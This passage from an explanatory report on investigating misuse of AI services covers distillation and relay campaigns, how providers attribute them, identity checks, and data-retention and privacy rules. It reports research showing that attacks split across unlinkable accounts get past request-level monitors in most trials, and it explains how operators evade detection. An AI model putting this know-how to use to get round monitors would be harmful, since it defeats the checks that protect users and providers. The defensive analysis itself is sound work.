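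Some of the people behind the requests don't know they are using the provider's model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was behind the 5,380-account relay described earlier and was silently forwarding its customers' requests to Claude. The customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One of them, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage. To Anthropic, most of the relay's accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

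A reseller can also be part of the campaign. Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory, set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to the laboratory. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had created it to collect customers' exchanges for training. If so, the customers may have asked ordinary questions, and MiniMax would have collected the exchanges after the answers left Anthropic's systems.

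### When the account holder is the victim

When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the usual evidence points to the key's owner. One extortion group used a stolen key for about three weeks. It was among the suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. The group used the key to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity platform, according to Anthropic's September report.

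After the theft, the account's requests may start to come from new network addresses, arrive at different hours or cover subjects unrelated to the company's business. Investigators then need to split the account into two points in the graph, one for its activity before the theft and one for its activity after. If they leave it as one, the company's other accounts will appear to belong to the extortion group, and a ban could shut the company out of its own service.

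The affiliates also show that accounts with no obvious link may not be independent. They seemed to have their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they were part of the same overall operation.

### When the records can't settle it

Suppose three accounts ask for ordinary scripts, one to list files, one to compress them and one to upload them. Three strangers with unrelated jobs might control the accounts, or one attacker might control all three and combine the scripts into a tool for stealing data. The requests, accounts and times would be identical in either case.

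Sun and colleagues use such a pair of worlds in their proof in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. A monitor that receives identical records must make the same decisions in both worlds, so it can't stop the attacker without also refusing the strangers. More computation doesn't help, because embeddings, classifier scores and further samples from the model all derive from the same requests and are therefore the same in both worlds.

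The proof allows the monitor to use every link that the service can make from accounts, timing and routing, and it applies to the links that are still missing after that. It therefore doesn't imply that these signals are useless.

The experiments measure how much the missing links weaken monitoring. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, and none both stopped the attacks and stayed within the 1% and 0.5% limits on refusals described earlier. The table compares the best practical monitor that stayed within those limits with three artificial ones.

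| What the monitor knows | Attacks that succeed | Benign requests for the same functions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Request text and earlier requests (best practical monitor) | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exactly what each request provides, in one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| The same, in a separate record for each identity | 100% | 0% |
| Who receives each answer | 0% | 0% |

The two monitors in the middle both interpret every request perfectly. One treats all users as a single suspect and refuses more than a fifth of innocent requests, while the other treats each new identity as a new person and misses every attack. Only the monitor with information about who receives the answers avoids both errors, and no provider has that information. On kinds of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks got past every monitor within the limits on the first attempt, and all succeeded by the second.

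These results apply to attackers whose identities the service can't connect. Sun and colleagues did not measure how often real operators keep their identities separate, and Anthropic's cases show that many leave traces that connect them.

They argue that evidence from outside the requests would help, such as reliable identity linkage, payment records or an established reputation. Making new identities hard to obtain would also limit how often an attacker can try again. Alternatively, a provider could restrict what people can do with the answers, for example by running code only in a closed environment.

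Their calculations also suggest that recognising customers lets a monitor stop attacks while refusing fewer benign requests. A monitor that knew exactly what each request provides could stop every attack limited to one attempt by refusing about 0.8% of the matching benign requests, if those requests kept coming from the same familiar groups. If every benign request came from a new identity, the monitor would have to refuse 17.5% of them. Even with familiar groups, 37% of attacks would succeed if the attacker could try twice, and 92% if the attacker could try sixteen times.

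### Identity checks

A provider can respond by asking people to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that an individual needs a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie, which biometric matching compares with the photo on the ID. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

Anthropic said it was introducing identity checks for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. The September report says that signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country can trigger a check, and that Anthropic bans accounts that fail. Anthropic had already strengthened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said distillers exploited most often to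 set up fraudulent accounts.

An identity check can make it harder to replace a banned account, and two accounts verified with the same passport are much more strongly linked than two that share a network address. But the check identifies the person who passed it, who may not be the one writing the requests. It doesn't identify a reseller's customers, for example, or someone using an API key stolen from a verified company.

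The checks also exclude honest people. Anthropic refuses digital IDs, student cards, temporary paper documents and photocopies, so someone waiting for a replacement passport may have nothing acceptable to show. If 1% of honest users can't or won't complete a check, asking all 10 million users of a service would exclude 100,000 of them, while asking only 50,000 suspicious accounts would exclude at most 500. But selective checks miss any operator whose accounts never look suspicious.

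Identity checks also raise privacy concerns. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic, which can view the records when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and never to train models. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates object to AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of users as a condition of access. It adds that the US Government Accountability Office has called the concentration of such data with vendors a systemic concern. Anthropic has not disclosed what share of users will face a check.

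Providers could limit both problems by reserving checks for the most dangerous capabilities. After its biology investigations, Anthropic concluded that programmes for trusted users were the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities. Sun and colleagues also suggest privacy-preserving credentials, which can let someone prove a fact, such as having passed a check, without revealing their name to the provider. Somebody would still have to do the original check, and people without acceptable documents still couldn't pass it.

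## Naming the person or organisation behind a campaign

Investigators may link a set of accounts to one operator but still know that operator only by a label, such as GTG-20006, Anthropic's label for one espionage actor. Attribution replaces the label with the name of a person, company or government. Security and intelligence analysts have worked on this for decades, mostly while investigating break-ins to computer networks. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, calls the process tedious but notes that analysts have attributed a lot of the significant activity.

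### Levels of analysis

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. At the technical level, analysts ask how an intrusion happened. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker would run it. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. An investigation can start at any level. For example, a tip about a government's plans may prompt a technical search.

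Answers are usually less certain at the strategic level, where analysts have less direct evidence and rely more on assumptions. For example, logs can show how intruders got in, but they don't record a motive.

The uncertainty also accumulates. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that one team runs a group of accounts. If one team does run them, there is a 90% chance that it works for a certain laboratory, and if that is also true, an 80% chance that the laboratory's managers ordered the campaign. The chance that the managers ordered it is then about 68%. If there is a 30% chance that, having ordered it, they did so because a government told them to, the chance of government direction is about 21%.

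Rid and Buchanan think that identifying individual hackers can help identify the organisation behind them, because hackers don't show whom they work for. In 2014 the security company CrowdStrike traced the handle "cpyy" to a man in Shanghai through registration data. Photographs in his online albums, some in a folder called "office", led the company to the headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several sources agreed, but report that two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into online personas.

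The range of sources matters most at the strategic level. When intruders broke into the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies in the late 1990s, investigators used intercepted communications and human sources as well as computer logs. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. An AI provider can see its own platform in great detail, but it has no human sources or intercepted communications. Rid and Buchanan think states with capable intelligence agencies are better placed to attribute attacks than even the most capable companies.

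### The Diamond Model

The Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013, is a common way to organise the evidence. It describes every hostile event by four features: an adversary, a capability, the infrastructure that delivers it and a victim. Analysts start from a feature they know and use it to find the others. In a jailbreak campaign, the capability might be a prompt template and the infrastructure a pool of accounts. An investigator could go from the template to the accounts, then to a payment card, and then to a possible adversary.

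Attacks that use the same capability may come from different adversaries. Rid and Buchanan cite a FireEye report on "digital quartermasters", suppliers that give the same software to several hacking groups. They also contrast commonly used code, which is weak evidence of who is using it, with the rare modules found in both Stuxnet and Duqu. Because that code was not widely available, researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both pieces of malware. Similarly, a jailbreak template that appears in two campaigns is stronger evidence of a common source if it is private than if it is public.

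The model is more useful for organising evidence than for weighing it. An analyst can fill in all four features and still have identified only a reseller. Rid and Buchanan warn that the model's mathematical notation may suggest more precision than an investigation can achieve.

### Competing hypotheses

Analysts who already have a suspect in mind can easily read each new clue as confirmation. To counter this, they can list the rival explanations and check how well each clue fits each one. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, turned this into a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts using it give the most weight to evidence against a hypothesis, because a clue that fits every hypothesis can't help them choose.

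In an invented case, a provider finds the user name of a laboratory's engineer in the data attached to a campaign's requests.

| Evidence | The laboratory ordered it | The engineer acted privately | An outsider framed the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's user name appears | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The requests cost $2 million | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |
| The requests match a product that the laboratory announces a month later | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |

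The user name is the most striking clue, but it fits all three explanations equally well. The cost and the secret product are more useful for telling them apart. The table also includes only the explanations that somebody thought of. For example, all three could be wrong if the engineer had left for another company in the spring.

### Planted evidence

Some attackers plant clues that point to someone else. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it, and this record matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at Kaspersky found that the record didn't fit the rest of the program, so somebody had copied it there. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

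Many traces in an AI provider's records would be easy to fake. An operator can write prompts in a foreign language, choose a misleading handle or put a competitor's name in an uploaded file. It takes more effort to keep another country's office hours for months, and paying from a company's bank account requires access to it. Traces that are hard to fake, or that operators don't know they are leaving, therefore deserve more weight.

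A false identity can also implicate a bystander. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes articles on African news sites by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no sign of him in the university's library or Norway's national research records. A photograph said to show him also appeared on an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg. An investigator who relied on the photograph could have accused the student, whose picture the operators may have taken from the internet.

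### Probability and confidence

US intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary for uncertain judgements. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, assigns these ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
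| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and depends on the quality of the sources and reasoning. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can say with high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads. An investigator who has found one payment card in a company's name may think it likely that the company is paying, but with low confidence, because the judgement would no longer hold if the card turned out to be stolen. The directive tells analysts not to combine a confidence level and a probability term in one sentence, because readers confuse the two.

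Providers don't have to follow the directive. OpenAI judged that two scam networks "very likely" originated in Cambodia and that the supposed Hong Kong consultants "likely" originated in China. It gave no percentages, so readers can tell which judgement OpenAI was surer of, but not by how much. "Consistent with" is weaker than either term, because the same evidence may also fit several other explanations.

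### The keyboard, the employer and the state

The person typing the prompts may work for someone else, who may in turn have a client. In 2025 a network of accounts used ChatGPT to write comments about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. OpenAI connected the activity from Pakistan to a for-hire actor. The user there asked ChatGPT for help carrying out someone else's instructions, which required each fake account to post 20 times a day. A Russian-speaking user asked ChatGPT to translate instructions apparently meant for a colleague in Pakistan. OpenAI could see that other people were directing the work, but it did not name a client.

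The user of an account behind some of the pro-Russian material about Africa sometimes pasted in Russian instructions and feedback, and attributed them to a manager. This suggests that the user had a manager, but doesn't show who employed them both.

*Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how states can exploit this separation to hide their involvement. They can delegate operations to non-state agents, so that a technical investigation leads only to the agents. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake. Rid and Buchanan imagine the Saudi government discovering that Shia activists in Saudi Arabia had carried out a cyberattack. Saudi investigators might assume that Iran had given the orders, even with little evidence.

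A government may also know about an operation without directing it. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that six Chinese companies had distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as the directive defines it, they left a 20–45% chance that the government didn't know.

Investigators can sometimes use earlier investigations to connect a user to an institution. The ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement described a website attacking dissidents as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same Chinese phrase appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had connected in 2024 to Spamouflage, a covert influence operation. In 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The phrase is rare enough to be good evidence of a link between the user and the site, but linking the user to law enforcement this way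 also depends on Meta's attribution being correct.

### Four published attributions

Providers have made claims of quite different strength about who was behind their campaigns.

| Provider and date | Actor | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, Chinese AI laboratories | Attributed with "high confidence" |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People working on behalf of Moonshot | Behind a "core cluster" of activity |
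| Anthropic, September 2026 | GTG-20006, possibly the Russian group Midnight Blizzard | "Consistent with public reporting" |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Rybar, a Russian media network | Accounts "linked to" the network |

### Anthropic on the three laboratories

Anthropic relied heavily on request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, which can include user identifiers and software details. It did not say which items it used, but it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the lab and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it combined metadata with evidence about infrastructure and compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product roadmap.

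Identifying a company's researchers is strong evidence that its staff were involved. Concluding that the company ordered the work requires a further inference, which is safer when the campaign is larger. DeepSeek's campaign involved about 150,000 exchanges, which one script sending a request every two seconds could complete in three and a half days. At that rate, Moonshot's 3.4 million would take 79 days and MiniMax's 13 million would take 10 months. A few employees could conceivably have run DeepSeek's campaign without permission, although the shared payment methods and coordinated timing suggest something more organised. The two larger campaigns are harder to explain as private projects.

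Some of the other evidence fits too many suspects to help much. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, including ones about dissidents and party leaders. Any Chinese laboratory, not just DeepSeek, would have an obvious use for these answers.

In the MiniMax campaign, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This suggests a well-run operation, but any serious distiller would want the newest model.

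A match with the roadmap could also be a coincidence. If a laboratory releases four models a year, and investigators look for activity in the four weeks before each release, about 31% of randomly chosen dates will match (16 weeks out of 52). Anthropic used timing to confirm a conclusion it had drawn from other evidence, which is a reasonable use of a weak clue. A detailed match between the content of the requests and an unannounced feature would be much stronger evidence.

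The main alternative explanation for the Moonshot match is that somebody else used the employees' details. The public profiles of senior staff are easy to copy, though it is hard to see why anyone would pay for millions of exchanges just to frame them. A reseller might also have relayed requests from Moonshot's staff along with those of other customers. The attribution could then be right, but the total of 3.4 million exchanges would be too high.

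Outsiders can check MiniMax's release dates but can't compare them with the traffic. They can't check the staff matches at all, because Anthropic published neither the metadata nor the names. Anthropic says industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms "in some cases", but doesn't specify which.

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed code to access American models. This makes it more plausible that DeepSeek's staff did the same with Claude, but doesn't confirm who controlled the accounts Anthropic found.

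Anthropic has a policy interest in the conclusion as well as a competitive one. It argues in its announcement that distillation makes Chinese laboratories look more innovative than they are and strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips, a policy the company has long supported. This interest is a reason to want evidence that others can examine, though it doesn't make the attribution wrong.

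### OpenAI on the core cluster

OpenAI described the July 2026 effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning as a coordinated campaign, but attributed only the core cluster to people working on behalf of Moonshot.

That phrase contains two claims, that the people were connected to Moonshot and that they were acting for the company. As Johnson noted, OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution, and cited security when it declined to share more.

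The company may have good reasons for this. If it revealed which trace had exposed the operators, they could remove it next time. It also said that other AI models had the same vulnerability, so details could help attackers target those models. But OpenAI could have described its evidence in general terms, as Anthropic did when it mentioned request metadata and staff profiles. That would reveal little to the operators and give readers some idea of the kind of claim they were being asked to accept.

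The users outside the core may have belonged to the same operation, bought access from the same reseller or found the technique independently. Moonshot might have ordered the core users' work, or a contractor might have collected the material hoping to sell it to the company. OpenAI may have evidence that rules out the contractor explanation, but readers can't tell.

Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability in August, which supports OpenAI's account of how the extraction worked but not its account of who did it. Because OpenAI shared information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, other providers could search their own records for the same operators, but the public can't run this check.

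Collecting a model's outputs is also different from training on them. In July, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. K3 was already out when the suspicious activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, so prompts from those days can't explain how Moonshot built it, whoever sent them.

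### Anthropic on GTG-20006

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic says its attribution of GTG-20006 is consistent with public reporting linking the actor to this group. It observed a Russian-speaking operator who used the handle "JackPoterz", and it considers the actor's targets and methods consistent with Russian state espionage.

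Language alone is weak evidence, because many criminals speak Russian, as do millions of people outside Russia. A handle can connect separate activities to one persona, as "cpyy" did for CrowdStrike, but Anthropic did not publish a real name or employer for "JackPoterz".

The targets are more informative. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the actor's plans and operations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, embassies and defence companies. The actor copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system. That design would clearly be useful to Russia's armed forces, but few ordinary criminals would have a use for it.

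Other thefts look less like espionage. The actor took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority, and registry data on more than half a million companies. An intelligence service might want these records, but criminals also trade in personal data. The actor could be a contractor who works for the Russian state and sells other material privately, or an independent group that chooses targets it expects Russia to pay for. Both explanations fit the language and most of the targets, so investigators would need evidence of who gave the orders or received the stolen files to rule them out.

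Agreement with public reporting is weaker evidence for the attribution than it would be if the two investigations had been independent. If Anthropic's analysts knew the earlier reports when they assessed the actor, they may have interpreted ambiguous clues the same way.

Outsiders can examine this case better than either of the distillation cases. Anthropic named the malware and listed indicators, which are technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own records. Microsoft had also published a report in July 2026 on the method that the actor used against hotel Wi-Fi guests. Victims and security companies can check whether the attacks happened and whether they are related, but the link to "JackPoterz" depends on records that only Anthropic holds.

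### OpenAI on Rybar

OpenAI based its Rybar attribution largely on comparing what its models had written with what appeared online. In one case, a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Four Telegram accounts posted comments from another batch. None of these accounts declared a connection with Rybar.

OpenAI found six different texts from the same batch, so the six accounts must have got their tweets from a common source. Copying can't easily explain the tweets, because if five accounts had repeated a tweet from the sixth, all six texts would have been the same. One person may have controlled all six accounts, or the source may have distributed the tweets to clients or sympathisers. OpenAI could not confirm how the texts got from ChatGPT to X, and says that the accounts sometimes posted material its models had not generated.

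Other evidence supports the link to Rybar itself. Rybar's social media accounts and main website published some of the generated content. The main user also asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to clients, and another prompt concerned a plan for what seemed to be an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. A fan who supplied a few posts would be unlikely to have such documents, but a freelancer or an outside sales agent might, and OpenAI's phrase "linked to" covers outsiders as well as employees.

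Unless X or the account holders have deleted the posts, anyone can look them up and confirm that different accounts published them. Only OpenAI can confirm that ChatGPT wrote the texts before the accounts posted them. X could test whether one operator controlled the six accounts by comparing their login records, which neither OpenAI nor the public can see.

### Responses from the accused

Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment before CyberScoop published an article about Kimi K3 in July 2026. Johnson asked the company again in September, and his article includes no reply. This silence is weak evidence, because a company's lawyers may recommend it whether or not the accusation is true.

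Others disputed the charge that Moonshot had stolen American technology to build K3. In the South China Morning Post article *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and that some cited the model's technical innovations. The objection about evidence is stronger, since a laboratory can distill a competitor's model and also have new ideas of its own. Researchers raised it in response to the US government's claims in July, before OpenAI announced what it had found.

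On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The point about distillation is correct, but the dispute is about fraudulent accounts and breaches of the providers' terms, which the general acceptance of distillation doesn't excuse.

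A company wrongly named as being behind a campaign would find it hard to clear itself. It can't examine the provider's records, and it can't prove that none of its employees ever used one of thousands of unnamed accounts. If the provider gave it a list of the accounts and dates, it could at least check them against its own payments and network logs. An independent reviewer with access to both sets of records could check more thoroughly.

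### Why sophistication no longer identifies the attacker

Anthropic argues that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI supplies much of the skill and labour that only large teams used to have. Investigators used to treat a complex, well-resourced attack as a sign that a government was involved. Anthropic's September report describes campaigns against multiple victims by a politically motivated hacker using stolen API keys, by financially motivated individuals and by a state espionage operator. Anthropic says each campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

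One reason is that methods spread quickly. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks largely autonomously. Anthropic has since seen the same method in every class of actor it investigated, and publicly available software now reproduces much of it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state is behind one operation in 20. If 80% of state operations are sophisticated, compared with 5% of the others, a sophisticated operation has about a 46% chance of being a state's work. If AI raises those shares to 85% and 50%, the chance falls to about 8%. Sophistication is then much weaker evidence of state involvement, even though a slightly larger share of state operations is sophisticated.

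AI agents may also weaken clues based on working hours and duplicated effort. Rid and Buchanan describe a US indictment of five Chinese military officers whose systems paused overnight, at weekends and for lunch, matching business hours in Shanghai. They also suggest that repeatedly attacking the same target after succeeding may indicate a large, badly coordinated organisation. But AI agents can work through the night, and one person running many of them could easily duplicate work. The times when a human steps in may still be informative. The people behind GTG-20006 mostly intervened to refine the instructions that drove their automated workflows, and those edits might follow office hours even if the attacks didn't.

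Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and it doesn't report how often investigators have suspected the wrong party because of a campaign's sophistication. Its claim is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

The problem is also worse for victims than for providers, because a victim sees only the finished attack, while the provider can see who needed help with what. One of the supposed Hong Kong consultants told ChatGPT they were novices and asked for simple, non-technical instructions for installing face-swapping software. A target who later saw a convincing fake face on a video call would have no way of knowing that the people behind it had needed this help.

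Operators with powerful tools still make mistakes. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used an automated system to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, but exposed the address of their own server and the credentials for several Telegram bots.

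## What privacy law and company policy allow investigators to read

Investigators can use only records that still exist and that they are allowed to open. Company policy mostly determines which records are kept and who may open them, and privacy law limits what that policy can allow.

### How long providers keep conversations

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a conversation with Claude from its storage within 30 days of a consumer deleting it. If automated systems flag the conversation as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. In the sixth year, an investigator could see that an account had scored highly for malware, but could not read what its user had asked.

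Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a 30-day limit for ordinary API traffic and the same longer periods for flagged conversations. OpenAI also keeps its API monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Google keeps prompts and answers from its Gemini API for 55 days. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's and other companies' models, has rules that vary by model.

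| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer apps | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary |
| Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | No abuse log | Prompts up to 90 days |
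| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and recent GPT models | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the rules for business data from its most capable models. By default, no employee can read a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one for a reason such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

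Authorised Google employees may also assess flagged prompts. But Google Cloud customers with a master agreement, a separately negotiated contract, are exempt by default from both flagged-prompt logging and human review when they use Google's own models. Large companies typically have such contracts, so Google may scrutinise some of its highest-traffic customers the least.

A reviewer may also see text without knowing whose it is. For unpaid use of the API, Google disconnects conversations from the user's account and API key before quality reviewers see them, according to its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. This protects users, but a reviewer who noticed the same odd template twice couldn't tell whether it came from one account or two.

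### Looking back over months

Suppose a campaign sends 10,000 API requests at an even rate over 150 days, and a classifier flags 2% of them. The provider keeps flagged requests for two years and everything else for 30 days. An investigator who opens the case on the last day will find all 2,000 requests from the past 30 days but only 160 of the 8,000 sent earlier, for a total of 2,160, or about 22% of the campaign.

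The 160 requests are also unrepresentative, because they are the ones that looked most harmful. If the operators began with innocent-looking tests, the investigator may date the start of the campaign too late. Accounts that the operators dropped early may have left no text, in which case any early slip, such as a real name in a prompt, is lost.

Opening a case sooner helps preserve evidence, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both let them keep data longer for enforcement. But a provider can do this only for accounts it already suspects. If investigators link an account to the campaign in the third month, the provider may already have deleted the account's requests from the first two.

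Other records can remain after the text is gone. OpenAI treats account information, billing and usage statistics as separate from customer content. Its zero-retention option also keeps the administrative audit logs, which OpenAI says record changes to users and API keys. An investigator might therefore be able to link two accounts long after their prompts are gone, without being able to show what either was used for.

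A provider could also keep a fingerprint of each prompt after deleting the prompt itself. For its most capable models, Google Cloud allows automated processing that turns logged text into "anonymized shingles", the overlapping word sequences used to compare prompts. An analyst could use a stored fingerprint to see that an old request resembled a known template, but couldn't read the fingerprint to look for an innocent explanation.

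### Zero retention

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its Fable and Mythos models and began keeping business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days. It gave best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that stored data helps detect. The attacker rewords one prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets through, and a monitor can't count the variations without a record of earlier requests.

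Anthropic expected its data-logging requirement to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, according to a company report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the requirement overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated.

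OpenAI proposed a different solution in August, described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related interactions without letting staff read them. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, dates the start of the rollout to 22 September and explains how the system works:

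1. A classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or the system selects one as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to storage that the customer controls, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps only an index and a reference to the record.
3. If automated checks find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but doesn't see the text.
4. The customer can examine its own records and decide whether to share them with OpenAI.

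Anthropic then announced a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that can keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings to the customer's staff. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their internal business applications until the system is ready. This temporary exception again limits what investigators can read, partly undoing the effect of the June rule.

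In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said Anthropic and OpenAI originally disagreed over evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider the alert. Anthropic's new system moves it much closer to OpenAI's position.

Leaving the case with the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's API key, the bank's security staff are the best people to recognise that the traffic isn't theirs. But if the customer is running the campaign or reselling access, the warning goes to a suspect. The life-science platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 falls between these cases. Its users reached Claude through zero-retention partners, so a warning might have gone to a partner that knew little about those users.

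OpenAI can still act against an account based on an alert. But if the alert gives only a category and severity, investigators can't tell from it whether the user was an attacker or a student on a security course. Tetali, who leads this kind of work at OpenAI, lists appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges in the summary of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

For severe risks, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer on particular models, then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. It must first notify the customer in writing. The notice might be welcome to an honest company with a rogue employee, but it gives a dishonest company a chance to move its work elsewhere. The change also can't recover any text from before the notice.

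Amazon's cloud business, AWS, requires customers of its Bedrock service to agree to share data with the model's provider, Anthropic, before they can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS warned customers this data would leave its security boundary, but Anthropic states on its help page that retained data stays in AWS. These statements conflict, and where the data is kept affects how easily Anthropic can compare a Bedrock customer with accounts on its own service.

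InfoQ adds that providers never saw the data for earlier models on Bedrock. If an operator had split a campaign between Anthropic's API and one of those models, Anthropic would have seen only the part that went through its API.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data. Providers that monitor for abuse will usually rely on the "legitimate interests" basis, which has three tests. The company must have a lawful interest, it must need the data for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, so disputes are more likely to be about the other two tests.

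A classifier that scores every conversation and discards the harmless results intrudes only slightly on each user. It is far more intrusive for an analyst to read six months of somebody's conversations because one prompt resembled a known template. Under the principle of data minimisation, the analyst should first check whether less revealing evidence, such as a shared payment card, would answer the question.

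The GDPR sets no fixed limit on how long companies can keep data, but they must be able to justify the period they choose. Keeping ordinary API traffic for 30 days looks easier to defend than keeping anything a classifier flags for two years. If more than 99% of flags are false, as in the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the two-year rule would mostly preserve innocent people's conversations. A provider could reduce this problem by deleting conversations sooner when a reviewer has dismissed the flag.

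Purpose limitation bars a company from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. The rule matters in distillation cases because the requests can reveal a competitor's plans. Anthropic compared MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's public roadmap to support its attribution. If Anthropic passed the same prompts to its own product managers, it would be using evidence of abuse as commercial intelligence.

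Conversations also contain details of people's health, religion and politics. The GDPR gives these extra protection, and legitimate interests alone aren't enough to justify using them. The law is unsettled on how this applies when software scans everyone's conversations and picks up such details by accident.

A provider normally processes business customers' data on their instructions, so it needs contract terms that also let it monitor the data for its own purposes. This is one reason retention rules take up so much space in business contracts.

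### US law

US law gives providers more freedom to read their own records. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits unauthorised access to stored communications, but exempts conduct that the service's provider authorises. Courts haven't settled whether the Act covers a conversation with a chatbot at all. For access by the provider's own staff, the result is likely to be the same either way. (The Act's rules on disclosure matter more when a provider goes to the police.)

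A company's own promises may restrict its investigators more than privacy law does. A business customer can sue if the company breaches their contract, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about their data.

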